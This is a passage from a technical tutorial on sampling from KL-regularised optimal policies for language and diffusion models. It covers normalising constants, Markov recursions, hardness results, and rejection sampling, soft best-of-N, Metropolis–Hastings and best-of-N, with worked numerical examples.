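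Replacing the real reward with a linear predictor also introduces error. Karczewski and colleagues show that if the reward and its predictor are jointly Gaussian under the reference policy, the divergence between the two optimal policies is 1 − R² times the divergence of the reference policy from the true optimum. Here R² is the share of the reward's variance that the predictor explains, so a predictor with R² = 0.8 leaves a fifth of the original divergence.

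With a diffusion model as the reference policy, the shape of the reward determines whether efficient sampling is possible. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, prove that linear rewards always allow efficient approximate sampling, assuming bounded data and exact knowledge of the model's score functions, which carry the same information as its denoiser. Concave quadratic rewards can make sampling intractable even if they depend on only one direction, meaning one weighted sum of the coordinates. (The denoiser equation above covers only quadratic rewards that curve equally in every direction.)

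Their proof uses the partition problem, which is the problem of deciding whether d given integers can each be assigned a plus or minus sign so that the total is zero. The reference policy chooses the signs at random, and the reward is −(d + 5) times the square of the signed total. If a solution exists, the optimal policy gives solutions at least 200/201 of its probability, so anyone who could sample from it efficiently could solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard. The hard instances contain enormous integers. The problem is easy for small integers because few running totals are possible and an algorithm can track them all. Moitra and colleagues therefore note that their theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the reward's coefficients.

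### Independent tokens

Suppose that the reference policy draws each of T tokens independently from the same distribution p, and that the reward is a sum of token rewards r(y₁) + ... + r(y_T). Each response's weight is then a product with one factor per token, and the normalising constant is

Z = ( Σ_v p(v) exp(r(v)/β) )^T,

where v runs over the vocabulary. The optimal policy also draws tokens independently, each with probability proportional to p(v) exp(r(v)/β). For V = 50,000 and T = 100, the calculation needs 50,000 terms instead of about 10^470. If A, B and C from the earlier example were tokens rather than whole responses, a two-token response at β = 0.25 would have Z = 5.277² = 27.8, and each position would contain C with probability 0.517.

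*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this case with a reward averaged over the tokens instead of summed. Averaging over T tokens divides each token's reward by T, which has the same effect as multiplying β by T. With four tokens and β = 0.25, each position behaves as if β were 1, and the probability of C falls from 0.517 to 0.109. A developer who switches from summed to averaged rewards without changing β therefore weakens the optimisation, especially for longer responses.

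Tokens in real text depend on one another, and reward models score whole responses. Relaxing either assumption can make the constant hard to compute, even if the other still holds. In the previous section's satisfiability example, the reference policy generated independent random bits, and the reward alone made the problem hard.

### Markov text

A Markov model allows some dependence between tokens. It moves between a limited number of states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the optimal policy for such a model when the reward is a sum over pairs of adjacent states. Such a reward can discourage immediate repetition or favour particular words.

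Let P(a, b) be the reference probability of moving from state a to state b, and r(a, b) the reward for that move. Combine the two in a matrix

G(a, b) = P(a, b) exp(r(a, b)/β).

The weight of a sequence is the product of the entries of G along its path. Adding up the weights of all paths one at a time would take too long, but the paths that reach the same state at the same step share all their possible continuations. Let h_t(a) be the total weight of the continuations from state a after t steps. At the end nothing remains, so h_T(a) = 1 for every state. Working backwards,

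h_t(a) = Σ_b G(a, b) h_{t+1}(b).

If the text starts in state a, then Z = h_0(a). If the start is random, Z is the average of h_0 over the starting distribution, and the optimal policy chooses the starting state with probability proportional to its reference probability times h_0. At step t, the optimal policy moves from a to b with probability

G(a, b) h_t(b) / h_{t−1}(a).

Summing these probabilities over b gives one because of the recursion. Multiplying them along a path cancels each h in a numerator with the same h in the next denominator. This leaves the product of the entries of G divided by h_0 for the starting state, which is the path's weight divided by Z.

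In a two-state example, the reference policy stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and moves from there to state 2 with probability 0.1. From state 2, it goes to each state with probability 0.5. Every step that ends in state 2, including a step from state 2 to itself, earns a reward of 1. The text takes two steps from state 1, and β = 1. Multiplying the second column of the transition matrix by e gives G the rows (0.9, 0.272) and (0.5, 1.359).

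The recursion starts with h_2 = (1, 1). Summing each row of G gives h_1 = (1.172, 1.859). Then Z = h_0(1) = 0.9 × 1.172 + 0.272 × 1.859 = 1.560. The first step goes to state 2 with probability 0.272 × 1.859 / 1.560 = 0.324, compared with 0.1 under the reference policy. One can check the result by enumerating all four paths.

| Path | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Optimal probability |
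|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.519 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.157 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.136 | 0.087 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.237 |

The optimal probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 is 0.324 on the first step and 0.232 on the second. It is higher on the first step because being in state 2 makes a second reward more likely. The simpler method of rescaling each row of G to sum to one and sampling from the result gives 0.272/1.172 = 0.232 on both steps, which is too low on the first but correct on the second, because no steps follow it.

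Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, far from the end of a long text, the transition probabilities approach fixed values that depend on the largest eigenvalue of G and its eigenvector. In the example, the eigenvalue is 1.564, and the optimal policy moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.425 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.869. It spends about 76% of its time in state 2, compared with 17% for the reference policy. They use the exact solution mainly as a benchmark for best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If N grows exponentially with text length, best-of-N approaches the optimal policy, per token, as texts grow longer.

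For 100 steps, the two-state model has 2^100 paths, about 10^30, but the recursion needs only 400 multiplications. The recursion can also handle rewards that depend on the whole text, if the state can record what matters. Suppose the reward is 1 if a text mentions Paris. Adding one bit to each state to record whether the word has appeared doubles the number of states, so the reward can be given on the move that first sets the bit. Pachet and Roy describe the same technique for constraints that a finite-state machine can check.

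The number of states limits when this recursion is practical. A model whose next token depends on the previous k − 1 tokens has V^(k−1) states, each with V possible successors, so one step of the recursion takes V^k multiplications. With V = 50,000, that is 2.5 billion for a model that looks back one token and about 10^14 for one that looks back two. Balasundaram and Rameshwar present modern language models as Markov models with a long context, which is formally correct for any model with a fixed context length. But with thousands of tokens of context, the recursion takes longer than enumerating every possible response of typical length.

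The solution has the same form beyond the Markov case. For sequential decision problems, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the optimal policy at each step is a Gibbs distribution based on each action's optimal long-run value. In the Markov case, that value is r(a, b) + β log h_t(b), where the second term is the soft value of the next state. For a general language model, this soft value depends on the entire text so far.

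### Knowing the constant without being able to sample

In the Markov case, the recursion gives the sampling probabilities as well as Z. In other problems, one can know Z exactly and still have no way to produce a response. Grouping responses by their reward turns the sum over responses into an average over reward values:

Z = average of exp(r/β) over the rewards of reference responses.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, show that Z depends only on the distribution of rewards under the reference policy. Suppose one reference policy writes only in French and another only in German, and their rewards have the same distribution. They have the same Z at every β, but their optimal policies have no response in common. Knowing Z is therefore not enough to determine the optimal policy.

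Rewards of 0 or 1, such as those from a correctness checker, give the simplest case. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, then

Z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β),

and the optimal policy succeeds with probability p exp(1/β)/Z. For p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, Z is 221 and the success rate rises from 1% to 99.6%. The formula gives the rate at which the optimal policy answers correctly, but someone who wants to sample from that policy still has to find a correct answer.

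The probability p that the reference policy answers correctly is usually unknown. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates β log Z for correctness rewards by drawing several responses from the reference policy and averaging exp(r/β). For p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the true value of β log Z is 0.54. With eight draws, there is a 92% chance that none is correct, which makes the estimate 0. If exactly one is correct, the estimate is 0.79.

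For rewards that vary continuously, Matrenok and colleagues make Z known by changing the reward. They replace each response's reward with its quantile, which is the fraction of reference responses that score no higher. A response that beats 90% of reference responses gets a reward of 0.9. Under the reference policy, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, so Z is the integral of exp(t/β) from 0 to 1:

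Z = β (exp(1/β) − 1).

The constant is 13.4 at β = 0.25 and about 2,200 at β = 0.1, for every prompt and every reference policy. Matrenok and colleagues use the known constant to train a policy on individual scored responses instead of pairs. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy returns a response from the reference policy's top tenth 63% of the time. The formula does not identify those responses, and even finding a given response's quantile requires comparing it with reference samples.

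Using quantiles also changes the optimal policy, because quantiles keep the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. In the three-response example, A, B and C have quantiles of 0.70, 0.95 and 1. At β = 0.25 their optimal probabilities are 0.453, 0.440 and 0.107, compared with 0.133, 0.350 and 0.517 under the original rewards. Z is 25.4 rather than the 13.4 that evenly spread quantiles would give, because the reward has only three possible values. For rewards with fewer than about ten values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating how often each value occurs and summing the terms of Z directly.

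Normally distributed rewards show how much the two tasks can differ in difficulty. If rewards under the reference policy have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then Z = exp(1/(2β²)), which at β = 0.1 is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating Z from samples with reasonable accuracy would take more than 10^40 responses. As in the Gaussian case with a linear reward, the optimal policy's rewards are centred at 1/β, here ten standard deviations above the reference mean. The reference policy exceeds that level about once in 10^23 responses. The formula is exact if rewards are still normally distributed that far from the mean, but nobody could collect enough responses to check, and a real reward model may not give any response so high a score.

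Conversely, when the reward is linear, the shifted denoiser samples from a diffusion model's optimal policy without computing Z.

### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

The exact methods for text rely on either independent tokens or a small number of states. Pachet and Roy show that without such a limit, computing the constant exactly can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count also answers that question.

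The proof reuses the model from the result on the most probable sequence. In that model, a response is one token shorter when the m random bits satisfy the formula. The condition is only that the response has the shorter of the two lengths. The probability of meeting this condition is the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2^m, so computing it exactly means counting the solutions.

Pachet and Roy study conditioning rather than rewards, but the formula for 0/1 rewards connects the two. Give a reward of 1 to responses of the shorter length and 0 to the others. Then Z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β), and solving for the success rate gives

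p = (Z − 1) / (exp(1/β) − 1).

Suppose the formula has three variables and is true when the third variable and at least one of the other two are true. Three of the eight settings satisfy it, so p = 0.375 and Z = 1.644 at β = 1. Given this value of Z, we could recover p and multiply it by eight to get the number of solutions. The reward is a length check that depends only on the token after the m bits. All the difficulty comes from the reference policy, whose stopping decision depends on every earlier token.

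Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes compact models with efficiently computable next-token probabilities, and it concerns the worst case, not any particular trained model. It does not rule out good approximations. In the construction at β = 1, Z always lies between 1 and e, so a developer could estimate it to within a few per cent from several thousand reference responses. That estimate would be too coarse to determine whether a formula with a hundred variables has one solution or none.

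The penalty strength β matters for sampling. If the formula has any solution, solutions have a reference probability of at least 2^−m. Once exp(1/β) reaches 2^m, the optimal policy gives them at least half of its probability, and a few samples would almost certainly include one. An efficient sampler for every such model would therefore solve satisfiability. For 100 variables this happens at β = 0.0144, which is within the range of 0.0001 to 0.1 that Matrenok and colleagues used to train on quantile rewards, which also lie between 0 and 1. The same argument applies when the reward is a checker for solutions to a hard problem. If the reference policy has any chance of solving the problem, sampling from the optimal policy at a small enough β produces a correct solution most of the time, and no method is likely to do that efficiently for every problem whose solutions a computer can check.

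At β = 1, sampling in this construction is easy even though computing Z exactly is #P-hard. Rejection sampling draws a response from the reference policy, accepts it if it has the shorter length, and otherwise accepts it with probability 1/e, repeating until a response is accepted. Accepted responses follow π* exactly, and the procedure needs fewer than three draws on average. At β = 0.0144, the same procedure needs about 2^99 draws if the formula has 100 variables and a single solution.

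## Sampling by drawing whole responses from the reference policy

Rejection sampling needed few draws in the last example because the reward had a known maximum and β was large. It samples exactly from π* for any reward with a known maximum, though it often needs many more draws. Two other procedures, soft best-of-N and Metropolis–Hastings, don't need a known maximum, but they sample from π* only approximately. All three use only draws from the reference policy and the rewards of those draws, without computing Z or the reference probability of a response.

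### Rejection sampling

Let r_max be the highest reward that any response can receive. The procedure draws a response y from π_ref and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). Otherwise it discards y and draws again. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, it accepts C every time, B with probability e^−2 = 0.135 and A with probability e^−4 = 0.018.

The chance that a single attempt draws y and accepts it is

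π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) = Z exp(−r_max/β) π*(y).

The factor Z exp(−r_max/β) is the same for every response. Since the probabilities π*(y) sum to one, this factor is also the probability that an attempt accepts a response. Dividing the probability of drawing and accepting y by this factor gives the probability of y among accepted responses, which is exactly π*(y). The procedure does not require computing Z.

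Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, describe this as a folklore result and apply it to image generators, which can produce an image but cannot readily compute its probability. A developer therefore cannot evaluate the KL penalty directly, but the accepted images still follow the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective.

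Attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, so the average number of draws per accepted response is

exp(r_max/β) / Z.

In the example this is 54.6/5.277, or 10.3 draws, though about 5% of samples take more than 30. Accepted responses are independent, so a thousand samples take about 10,300 draws.

The average number of draws also equals the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y), because this ratio is exp(r(y)/β)/Z and is highest for a top-scoring response. For C it is 0.517/0.05, again 10.3. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) calls this largest ratio the coverage coefficient. A high value means that the optimal policy gives some response much more often than the reference policy does.

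### The cost in the worst case and with a 0/1 reward

If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, Z is at least exp(r_min/β), so the expected number of draws per accepted response is at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 55 draws at β = 0.25, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The expected number approaches the limit when almost every reference response has the lowest reward and high-scoring responses are extremely rare. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the exponential number of draws as one of two objections to simulating the KL-regularised policy by rejection sampling.

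The limit on the expected number of draws is lower when the reference policy's typical reward is well above the minimum. Foster and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that this number is at most exp((r_max − r̄)/β), where r̄ is the reference policy's expected reward. In the example, r̄ is 0.175, so the limit is 27 draws.

The average number of draws per accepted response also has an upper limit that does not depend on β. If the reference policy gives top-scoring responses with total probability p, then Z is at least p exp(r_max/β), so the average is at most 1/p. In the example, p = 0.05 and the limit is 20. The average is 2.2 draws at β = 1, 10.3 at β = 0.25 and 19.3 at β = 0.1.

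For a reward of 0 or 1, the exact cost is

1 / (p + (1 − p) exp(−1/β)).

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the expected number of draws is 99.6, far below the exponential upper bound of 22,000. A developer who drew responses until one passed the checker would need 100 on average. Once β is this small, lowering it further hardly changes the number of draws.

With graded rewards, 1/p is often too large to be a useful limit, because the highest score might belong to a single text with a reference probability of e^−100. Anil and colleagues note that β is often small in practice, which makes acceptance rare. They say this is why practitioners turn to best-of-N, which always returns a response.

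### When the maximum is unknown or the draws run out

A correctness checker's maximum reward is 1, but a learned reward model usually has no known maximum, so a developer has to guess one. If the guess is too high by Δ, the output is still exact, but the average number of draws grows by a factor of exp(Δ/β). In the example, using 2 instead of 1 raises the average from 10.3 draws to 565.

A guess that is too low changes the output. The formula gives some responses an acceptance probability above 1, which the program has to treat as 1. Accepted responses then follow the optimal policy for a clipped reward, in which every score above the guess is lowered to the guess. More generally, Anil and colleagues prove that if a sampler accepts each y with probability A(y), the accepted responses follow the optimal policy for the reward β log A(y). With a guess of 0.5 in the example, the sampler accepts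 both B and C every time. It returns C with probability 0.127 instead of 0.517, and needs only 2.5 draws per sample. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate might mistake the error for an improvement.

Setting the guess to the highest reward seen so far is unsafe, because after ten draws there is a 60% chance that C has not appeared.

Foster and colleagues analyse a version that needs an upper bound on coverage instead of a maximum reward. It first averages exp(r/β) over N draws to estimate Z. It then takes up to N more draws, accepting each with probability exp(r/β) divided by M times the estimate. If it accepts none, it returns one extra reference draw. They prove that if M is at least four times the coverage coefficient, 8M log(4/δ) + 1 draws are enough for the output to follow π* except with probability at most δ. In the example, the formula gives about 2,000 draws for δ =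 0.01. With a known r_max, 46 attempts give the same failure probability, so most of the 2,000 draws are due to not knowing the maximum and to a conservative proof.

Any practical program has to limit its number of draws. With a limit of ten, it could make nine attempts and use the tenth draw if they all fail. In the example, all nine fail 40% of the time, and the output probabilities for A, B and C become 0.360, 0.310 and 0.330.

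A program could instead return nothing after a failure, and the responses it does return would still be exact samples for each prompt. But failures are more common on prompts where high-scoring responses are rare, so a collection of accepted responses from many prompts would contain too few for those prompts.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N always returns a response. It draws N responses y₁, ..., y_N from π_ref, gives each the weight w(y_i) = exp(r(y_i)/β), and returns one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Statisticians call this sampling-importance-resampling. With N = 1 it returns a sample from π_ref, and as N grows with β fixed, the distribution of its output approaches π*.

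*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a bound on the remaining distance for every N. Let P_N be the output distribution, and let CV be the coefficient of variation of w, which is its standard deviation under the reference policy divided by its mean, Z. The bound is

KL(π* || P_N) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N).

The proof begins with the exact output probability. The N draws are interchangeable, so the probability of returning y is N times the probability that the first draw is y and the procedure selects it:

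P_N(y) = π_ref(y) w(y) × average of 1/S, where S = (w(y) + w(Y₂) + ... + w(Y_N)) / N,

and Y₂, ..., Y_N are the other draws. The average of S is Z + (w(y) − Z)/N. By Jensen's inequality, the average of 1/S is at least the reciprocal of the average of S, and therefore

π*(y) / P_N(y) ≤ 1 + (w(y)/Z − 1)/N.

The KL divergence is the average under π* of the logarithm of the left-hand side. By Jensen's inequality again, this is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of w/Z under π* is 1 + CV², which gives the bound.

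In the example, CV² is 4.87, so the divergence is at most 0.40 nats with 10 draws and at most 0.048 with 100. For rewards between 0 and 1, CV² can be as high as sinh²(1/(2β)), which is 13 at β = 0.25 and about 5,500 at β = 0.1. In this worst case, the smallest β that guarantees a given divergence falls slowly as the number of draws grows. For a divergence of at most 0.05 nats, it is 0.33 with 100 draws and 0.13 with 10,000.

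*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also shows that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the maximum is 1, the expected reward falls short of the optimal policy's by a fraction of at most (C − 1)/(C − 1 + N), where C is the coverage coefficient. With N = 100 draws in the example, the bound is 8.5%, and the true shortfall is about 2%.

The paper states a matching lower bound as well, but it does not hold in general. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. According to the stated result, this distance can shrink no faster than 1/√N, and so the divergence can shrink no faster than 1/N. A case with two equally likely responses, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 1 contradicts this. The distance there is about 0.18/N, so it falls by a factor of 100 between N = 100 and N = 10,000, where the stated bound would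 allow a factor of only 10. For any finite set of responses, expanding the exact formula for large N gives

P_N(y) / π*(y) ≈ 1 + (1 + CV² − w(y)/Z)/N.

The distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, and the divergence falls at least as fast as 1/N². The upper bound remains valid but is loose when N is large. In the three-response example, soft best-of-100 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.141, 0.366 and 0.493. Its divergence is 0.0012 nats, about a fortieth of the upper bound of 0.048.

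A developer who needs several samples should draw a new set of N responses for each one, because selecting repeatedly from the same set tends to return the same few high-weight responses.

### Estimating the normalising constant from the same draws

The average weight of the N draws is an unbiased estimate of Z. Its standard error as a fraction of Z is CV/√N, which in the example is 70% with 10 draws and 22% with 100.

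Most individual estimates of Z are too low when a rare response contributes much of the total. C contributes 2.73 of the 5.277 in Z but appears in only 5% of draws. If ten draws include no C, which happens 60% of the time, the estimate averages 2.7. If they include one C, it averages 7.9. The errors cancel over many estimates, but a developer usually makes only one for each prompt. The logarithm of the estimate is too low even on average, by Jensen's inequality, and so is the resulting estimate of β log Z, the best attainable value of the objective.

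The number of draws needed for a rough estimate of Z is proportional to the coverage coefficient C. Foster and colleagues show that with 16C log(4/δ) draws, the estimate falls between a quarter of Z and twice Z with probability at least 1 − δ/2. For 99% confidence in the example, this is about 880 draws. The guarantee is conservative, because the standard error with that many draws is only 7%.

Statisticians often check weighted samples with the effective sample size,

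ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one draw has nearly all the weight. For large N it is close to N/(1 + CV²), which gives 17 for 100 draws in the example. A low value means the result depends on a few draws, so another set could give quite a different answer.

A high effective sample size is much weaker evidence, because the calculation includes only responses that have been drawn. Ten draws with seven As and three Bs have an effective sample size of 5.0. Replacing one A with a C lowers it to 2.2, even though the new set represents the optimal policy better.

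Rewards of 0 or 1 give a more extreme case. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, 100 draws have a 37% chance of including no correct answer. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 100, its maximum, even though the optimal policy answers correctly 99.6% of the time. If one of the 100 draws is correct, the effective sample size drops to 1.01. A developer who repeated the draws until the effective sample size was high would therefore end up with a set that contains no correct answers.

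### Metropolis–Hastings

Metropolis–Hastings sampling keeps one current response and considers replacing it with each new draw. Here the new draws come from π_ref and do not depend on the current response, a version called independence Metropolis–Hastings. The first draw becomes the current response y. Each later draw y′ replaces it with probability

min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β)),

and after N draws the procedure returns the current response. It always moves to a higher reward and sometimes moves to a lower one. In the example, it moves from A to C whenever it draws C, and accepts a move from C to A with probability 0.018.

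The general Metropolis–Hastings rule compares π*(y′)/π_ref(y′) with π*(y)/π_ref(y). The reference probabilities cancel within each ratio, and Z cancels between the two. To see why the rule leads to π*, suppose the current response already follows π*. The probability of being at y and moving to y′ is then

π*(y) π_ref(y′) min(1, w(y′)/w(y)) = π_ref(y) π_ref(y′) min(w(y), w(y′)) / Z.

The right-hand side is symmetric in y and y′, so moves in the two directions balance and the distribution does not change.

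In the example, the chance that the current response is response C after N draws is 0.517 − 0.467 × 0.903^(N−1). This is 0.05 after one draw, 0.330 after ten, and within 0.00002 of the optimal value, 0.517, after 100. The factor 0.903 is also the chance that one attempt at rejection sampling fails. In general, the chance of drawing y′ and moving to it is at least π_ref(y′) exp((r(y′) − r_max)/β), which is the chance that a rejection sampler draws and accepts y′. The total variation distance from π* after N draws is therefore at most (1 − 1/C)^N, where C here is the coverage coefficient.

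Metropolis–Hastings achieves this without knowing r_max, but it's hard to tell when to stop, because a sampler that has never drawn a C looks much like one that has converged. A rejection sampler with a correct maximum, by contrast, has an exact sample as soon as it accepts a response. Successive current responses in Metropolis–Hastings are also correlated. Once the sampler in the example reaches C, it stays there for an average of 21 draws, so a developer who wants independent samples should start a new run for each one.

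The table compares the three procedures on the example. Rejection sampling uses the correct maximum and returns its last draw if it accepts none. The divergences are KL(output || π*), in nats. Multiplying a divergence by β gives how far the objective falls below its optimal value.

| Procedure | Probabilities of A, B, C with 10 draws | Divergence with 10 draws | Divergence with 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
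| Rejection sampling with a fallback | 0.360, 0.310, 0.330 | 0.173 | Below 10^−8 |
| Soft best-of-N | 0.231, 0.475, 0.294 | 0.107 | 0.0012 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 0.189, 0.481, 0.330 | 0.071 | Below 10^−8 |
| Optimal policy | 0.133, 0.350, 0.517 | 0 | 0 |

With ten draws, rejection sampling and Metropolis–Hastings return C equally often. When rejection sampling fails, though, its fallback is usually A, the lowest-scoring response.

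### How Metropolis–Hastings compares with soft best-of-N

The ordering of Metropolis–Hastings and soft best-of-N in the table holds generally. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis—Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, prove that with the same number of draws, the output of Metropolis–Hastings is never farther from the target than that of soft best-of-N. This holds for every convex f-divergence, a family that includes total variation and the KL divergence in both directions. Both procedures return high-weight responses too rarely. The proof runs them on shared randomness so that Metropolis–Hastings almost surely selects a weight at least as large as soft best-of-N does, and therefore corrects at least as much of the shortage.

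In their experiments, Kurennoy and colleagues combine several language models, each specialised for a different reward. The target is a weighted product of the models' probabilities for whole responses. If each model is exactly optimal for its own reward, with a common π_ref and β, this product is the optimal policy for the weighted average of the rewards. Instead of drawing from π_ref, the experiments draw from a decoder that multiplies the models' next-token probabilities and renormalises them at every step. Each response's weight is the product of the decoder's normalising factors. The experiments therefore did not test weights from a reward model. However, the theorem does not depend on where the weights come from, and Kurennoy and colleagues state that it extends to the soft best-of-N setting.

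The first experiment used three artificial policies with a vocabulary of four tokens and responses of three to ten tokens, so that a program could calculate the output distributions by enumeration. The five settings differed in response length and in how concentrated the policies were. The first Metropolis–Hastings update removed about 70–95% of the initial divergence. With nine draws, Metropolis–Hastings had a lower average divergence than soft best-of-N in all five settings, and in three of them it also did better than soft best-of-N with 51 draws.

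Kurennoy and colleagues then trained two versions of a small Gemma 4 model, one for accuracy and one for brevity, and tested them on 50 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. They limited continuations to four tokens, with eight choices for each token, so they could enumerate them all. Halfway through a response, with equal weights on the two models, the uncorrected decoder's average divergence from the target was 0.00131 nats. With two draws, Metropolis–Hastings removed 96.8% of this divergence and soft best-of-N removed 76.0%. The absolute differences were tiny, and with nine draws the average divergence was at most 0.00017 nats in any condition.

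The output distributions could not be calculated for full responses, so the comparison relied on task results. On the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, both procedures with 17 draws were more accurate than the uncorrected decoder, by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points for Metropolis–Hastings. The two procedures differed by at most 0.14 points, and the confidence intervals included zero. Majority voting over the same 17 responses was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than Metropolis–Hastings, although its answers were longer. The two procedures also had similar scores on a second task, which traded helpfulness against harmlessness.

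Metropolis–Hastings is thus the better default when the aim is to sample from π*, since it needs the same draws and scores. The evidence does not show that users would notice the difference. The full-response experiments cover one model family and two tasks, and with trained models the researchers could measure the gap between the two procedures only on the four-token continuations, where the decoder began very close to the target. On full GSM8K responses it began much farther away, with 95% lower bounds on its average divergence ranging from 0.74 to 1.64 nats, depending on the weights given to the two models. Both procedures reduced the divergence by at least these amounts, but the researchers could not measure which came closer to the target.

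### How many draws any such method needs

A procedure that returns one of its N draws can return y only if it has drawn y, so it returns y with probability at most 1 − (1 − π_ref(y))^N. In the example, ten draws include C with probability 0.40, which is below its optimal probability of 0.517, so any procedure with a fixed number of draws needs at least 15 to match π* there.

Rejection sampling averages 10.3 draws because it can stop early. No exact sampler that returns one of its draws can have a lower average. If a sampler makes D draws on average, the expected number that equal y is D × π_ref(y). This must be at least π*(y), because the sampler can return y only if it has drawn y. D is therefore at least π*(y)/π_ref(y) for every y, and so at least the coverage coefficient. Rejection sampling with the correct maximum averages exactly that many draws.

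An approximate sampler can use fewer draws if it neglects responses with extreme values of the ratio π*/π_ref. Huang and colleagues distinguish the ratio's largest value from its average under π*, which equals 1 + CV². In the example, the largest value is 10.3 and the average is 5.9. With many possible responses, the largest value can be exponentially greater than the average.

For long responses, Kurennoy and colleagues derive the smallest error that any selection rule can achieve, even one that knows every probability. They study a sequence of problems in which the logarithm of π*/π_ref varies more and more across responses. In the limit, the smallest total variation distance from π* is the probability, under π*, that π*/π_ref exceeds the number of draws. Both soft best-of-N and Metropolis–Hastings attain this minimum, so Metropolis–Hastings loses its advantage over soft best-of-N in this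 regime. If a response consists of many independent parts, the number of draws has to grow roughly as the exponential of KL(π* || π_ref), which is proportional to the response's length.

Suppose that A, B and C are tokens, and a response consists of 20 independent tokens whose rewards add up. The divergence is 20 × 1.106 = 22.1 nats, and e^22.1 is about 4 billion. With that many draws of whole responses, even the best selection rule would have a total variation distance of roughly one half. Exact rejection sampling would take about 2 × 10^20 draws. The token-by-token calculation in the previous section samples the same policy exactly with 20 draws from a table of three probabilities. Sampling whole responses takes so many more draws because it treats each response as an indivisible unit.

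Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for algorithms that also have to learn the reward. In their construction, one hidden response has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. The policies are exponential tilts of π_ref that use d features of each response, and the algorithm discovers a response's features only by drawing it. The algorithm may sample from any policy in this family, not just from π_ref. Even so, to come close to the optimal objective value, it must either ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses or make a number of draws of at least the order of

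min(C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2)),

where C is the largest coverage coefficient that the problem allows. The last term is the cost of searching blindly for a policy that favours the hidden response. When d is large, the algorithm has to rely on drawing that response by chance, and coverage determines how long this takes until the exponential limit in 1/β applies. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm for this family that needs a number of draws polynomial in the coverage coefficient, while the number of rewards it asks for does not depend on coverage.

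This lower bound assumes that the algorithm has no other information about the reward or the features, so it does not rule out fast sampling when the reward has a known structure, as in the Markov and linear cases. Poor coverage of whole responses also does not imply poor coverage at each step. Foster and colleagues point out that the optimal policy can raise the probability of an H-token response by a factor of 2^H while raising each token's probability, given the text before it, by at most a factor of 2.

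## Best-of-N: what it samples from and how close it comes

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N draws from the reference policy. Its output doesn't generally follow π*, but many developers choose it because it avoids the requirements of the samplers above. It needs no normalising constant, β or upper bound on the reward. It returns a response after exactly N draws, which can run in parallel, so developers know in advance how much computation each answer takes.

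Best-of-N also depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. Doubling every reward or taking its cube leaves the output unchanged, whereas π* would change. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that preference judgements alone reveal an order and not a scale. (The Bradley–Terry model does give rewards a scale, but only by assuming a formula for how often labellers disagree.)

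*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which best-of-N matched or beat KL-regularised training at the same divergence from the reference policy. No policy can have a higher expected reward than π* at the same divergence, so a trained policy that earns less reward than best-of-N must have fallen short of π*. These results therefore don't show that best-of-N reaches π*.

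### The distribution of the returned response

Let F(y) be the quantile of response y, the fraction of reference responses that score no higher. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N. Let F₋(y) be the probability that a reference response scores strictly lower than y. If no other response has the same reward as y, best-of-N returns y with probability

P_N(y) = F(y)^N − F₋(y)^N.

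In the three-response example, where the quantiles are 0.70, 0.95 and 1, best-of-14 returns A with probability 0.70^14 = 0.007, B with probability 0.95^14 − 0.70^14 = 0.481, and C with probability 1 − 0.95^14 = 0.512. If several responses tie and the program breaks ties at random, the formula gives the probability of the whole group, and each member's part of it is proportional to its reference probability.

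For ordinary text, each response has a tiny reference probability, so F₋(y) is only slightly below F(y). The difference between the two powers is then approximately

P_N(y) ≈ π_ref(y) × N F(y)^(N−1),

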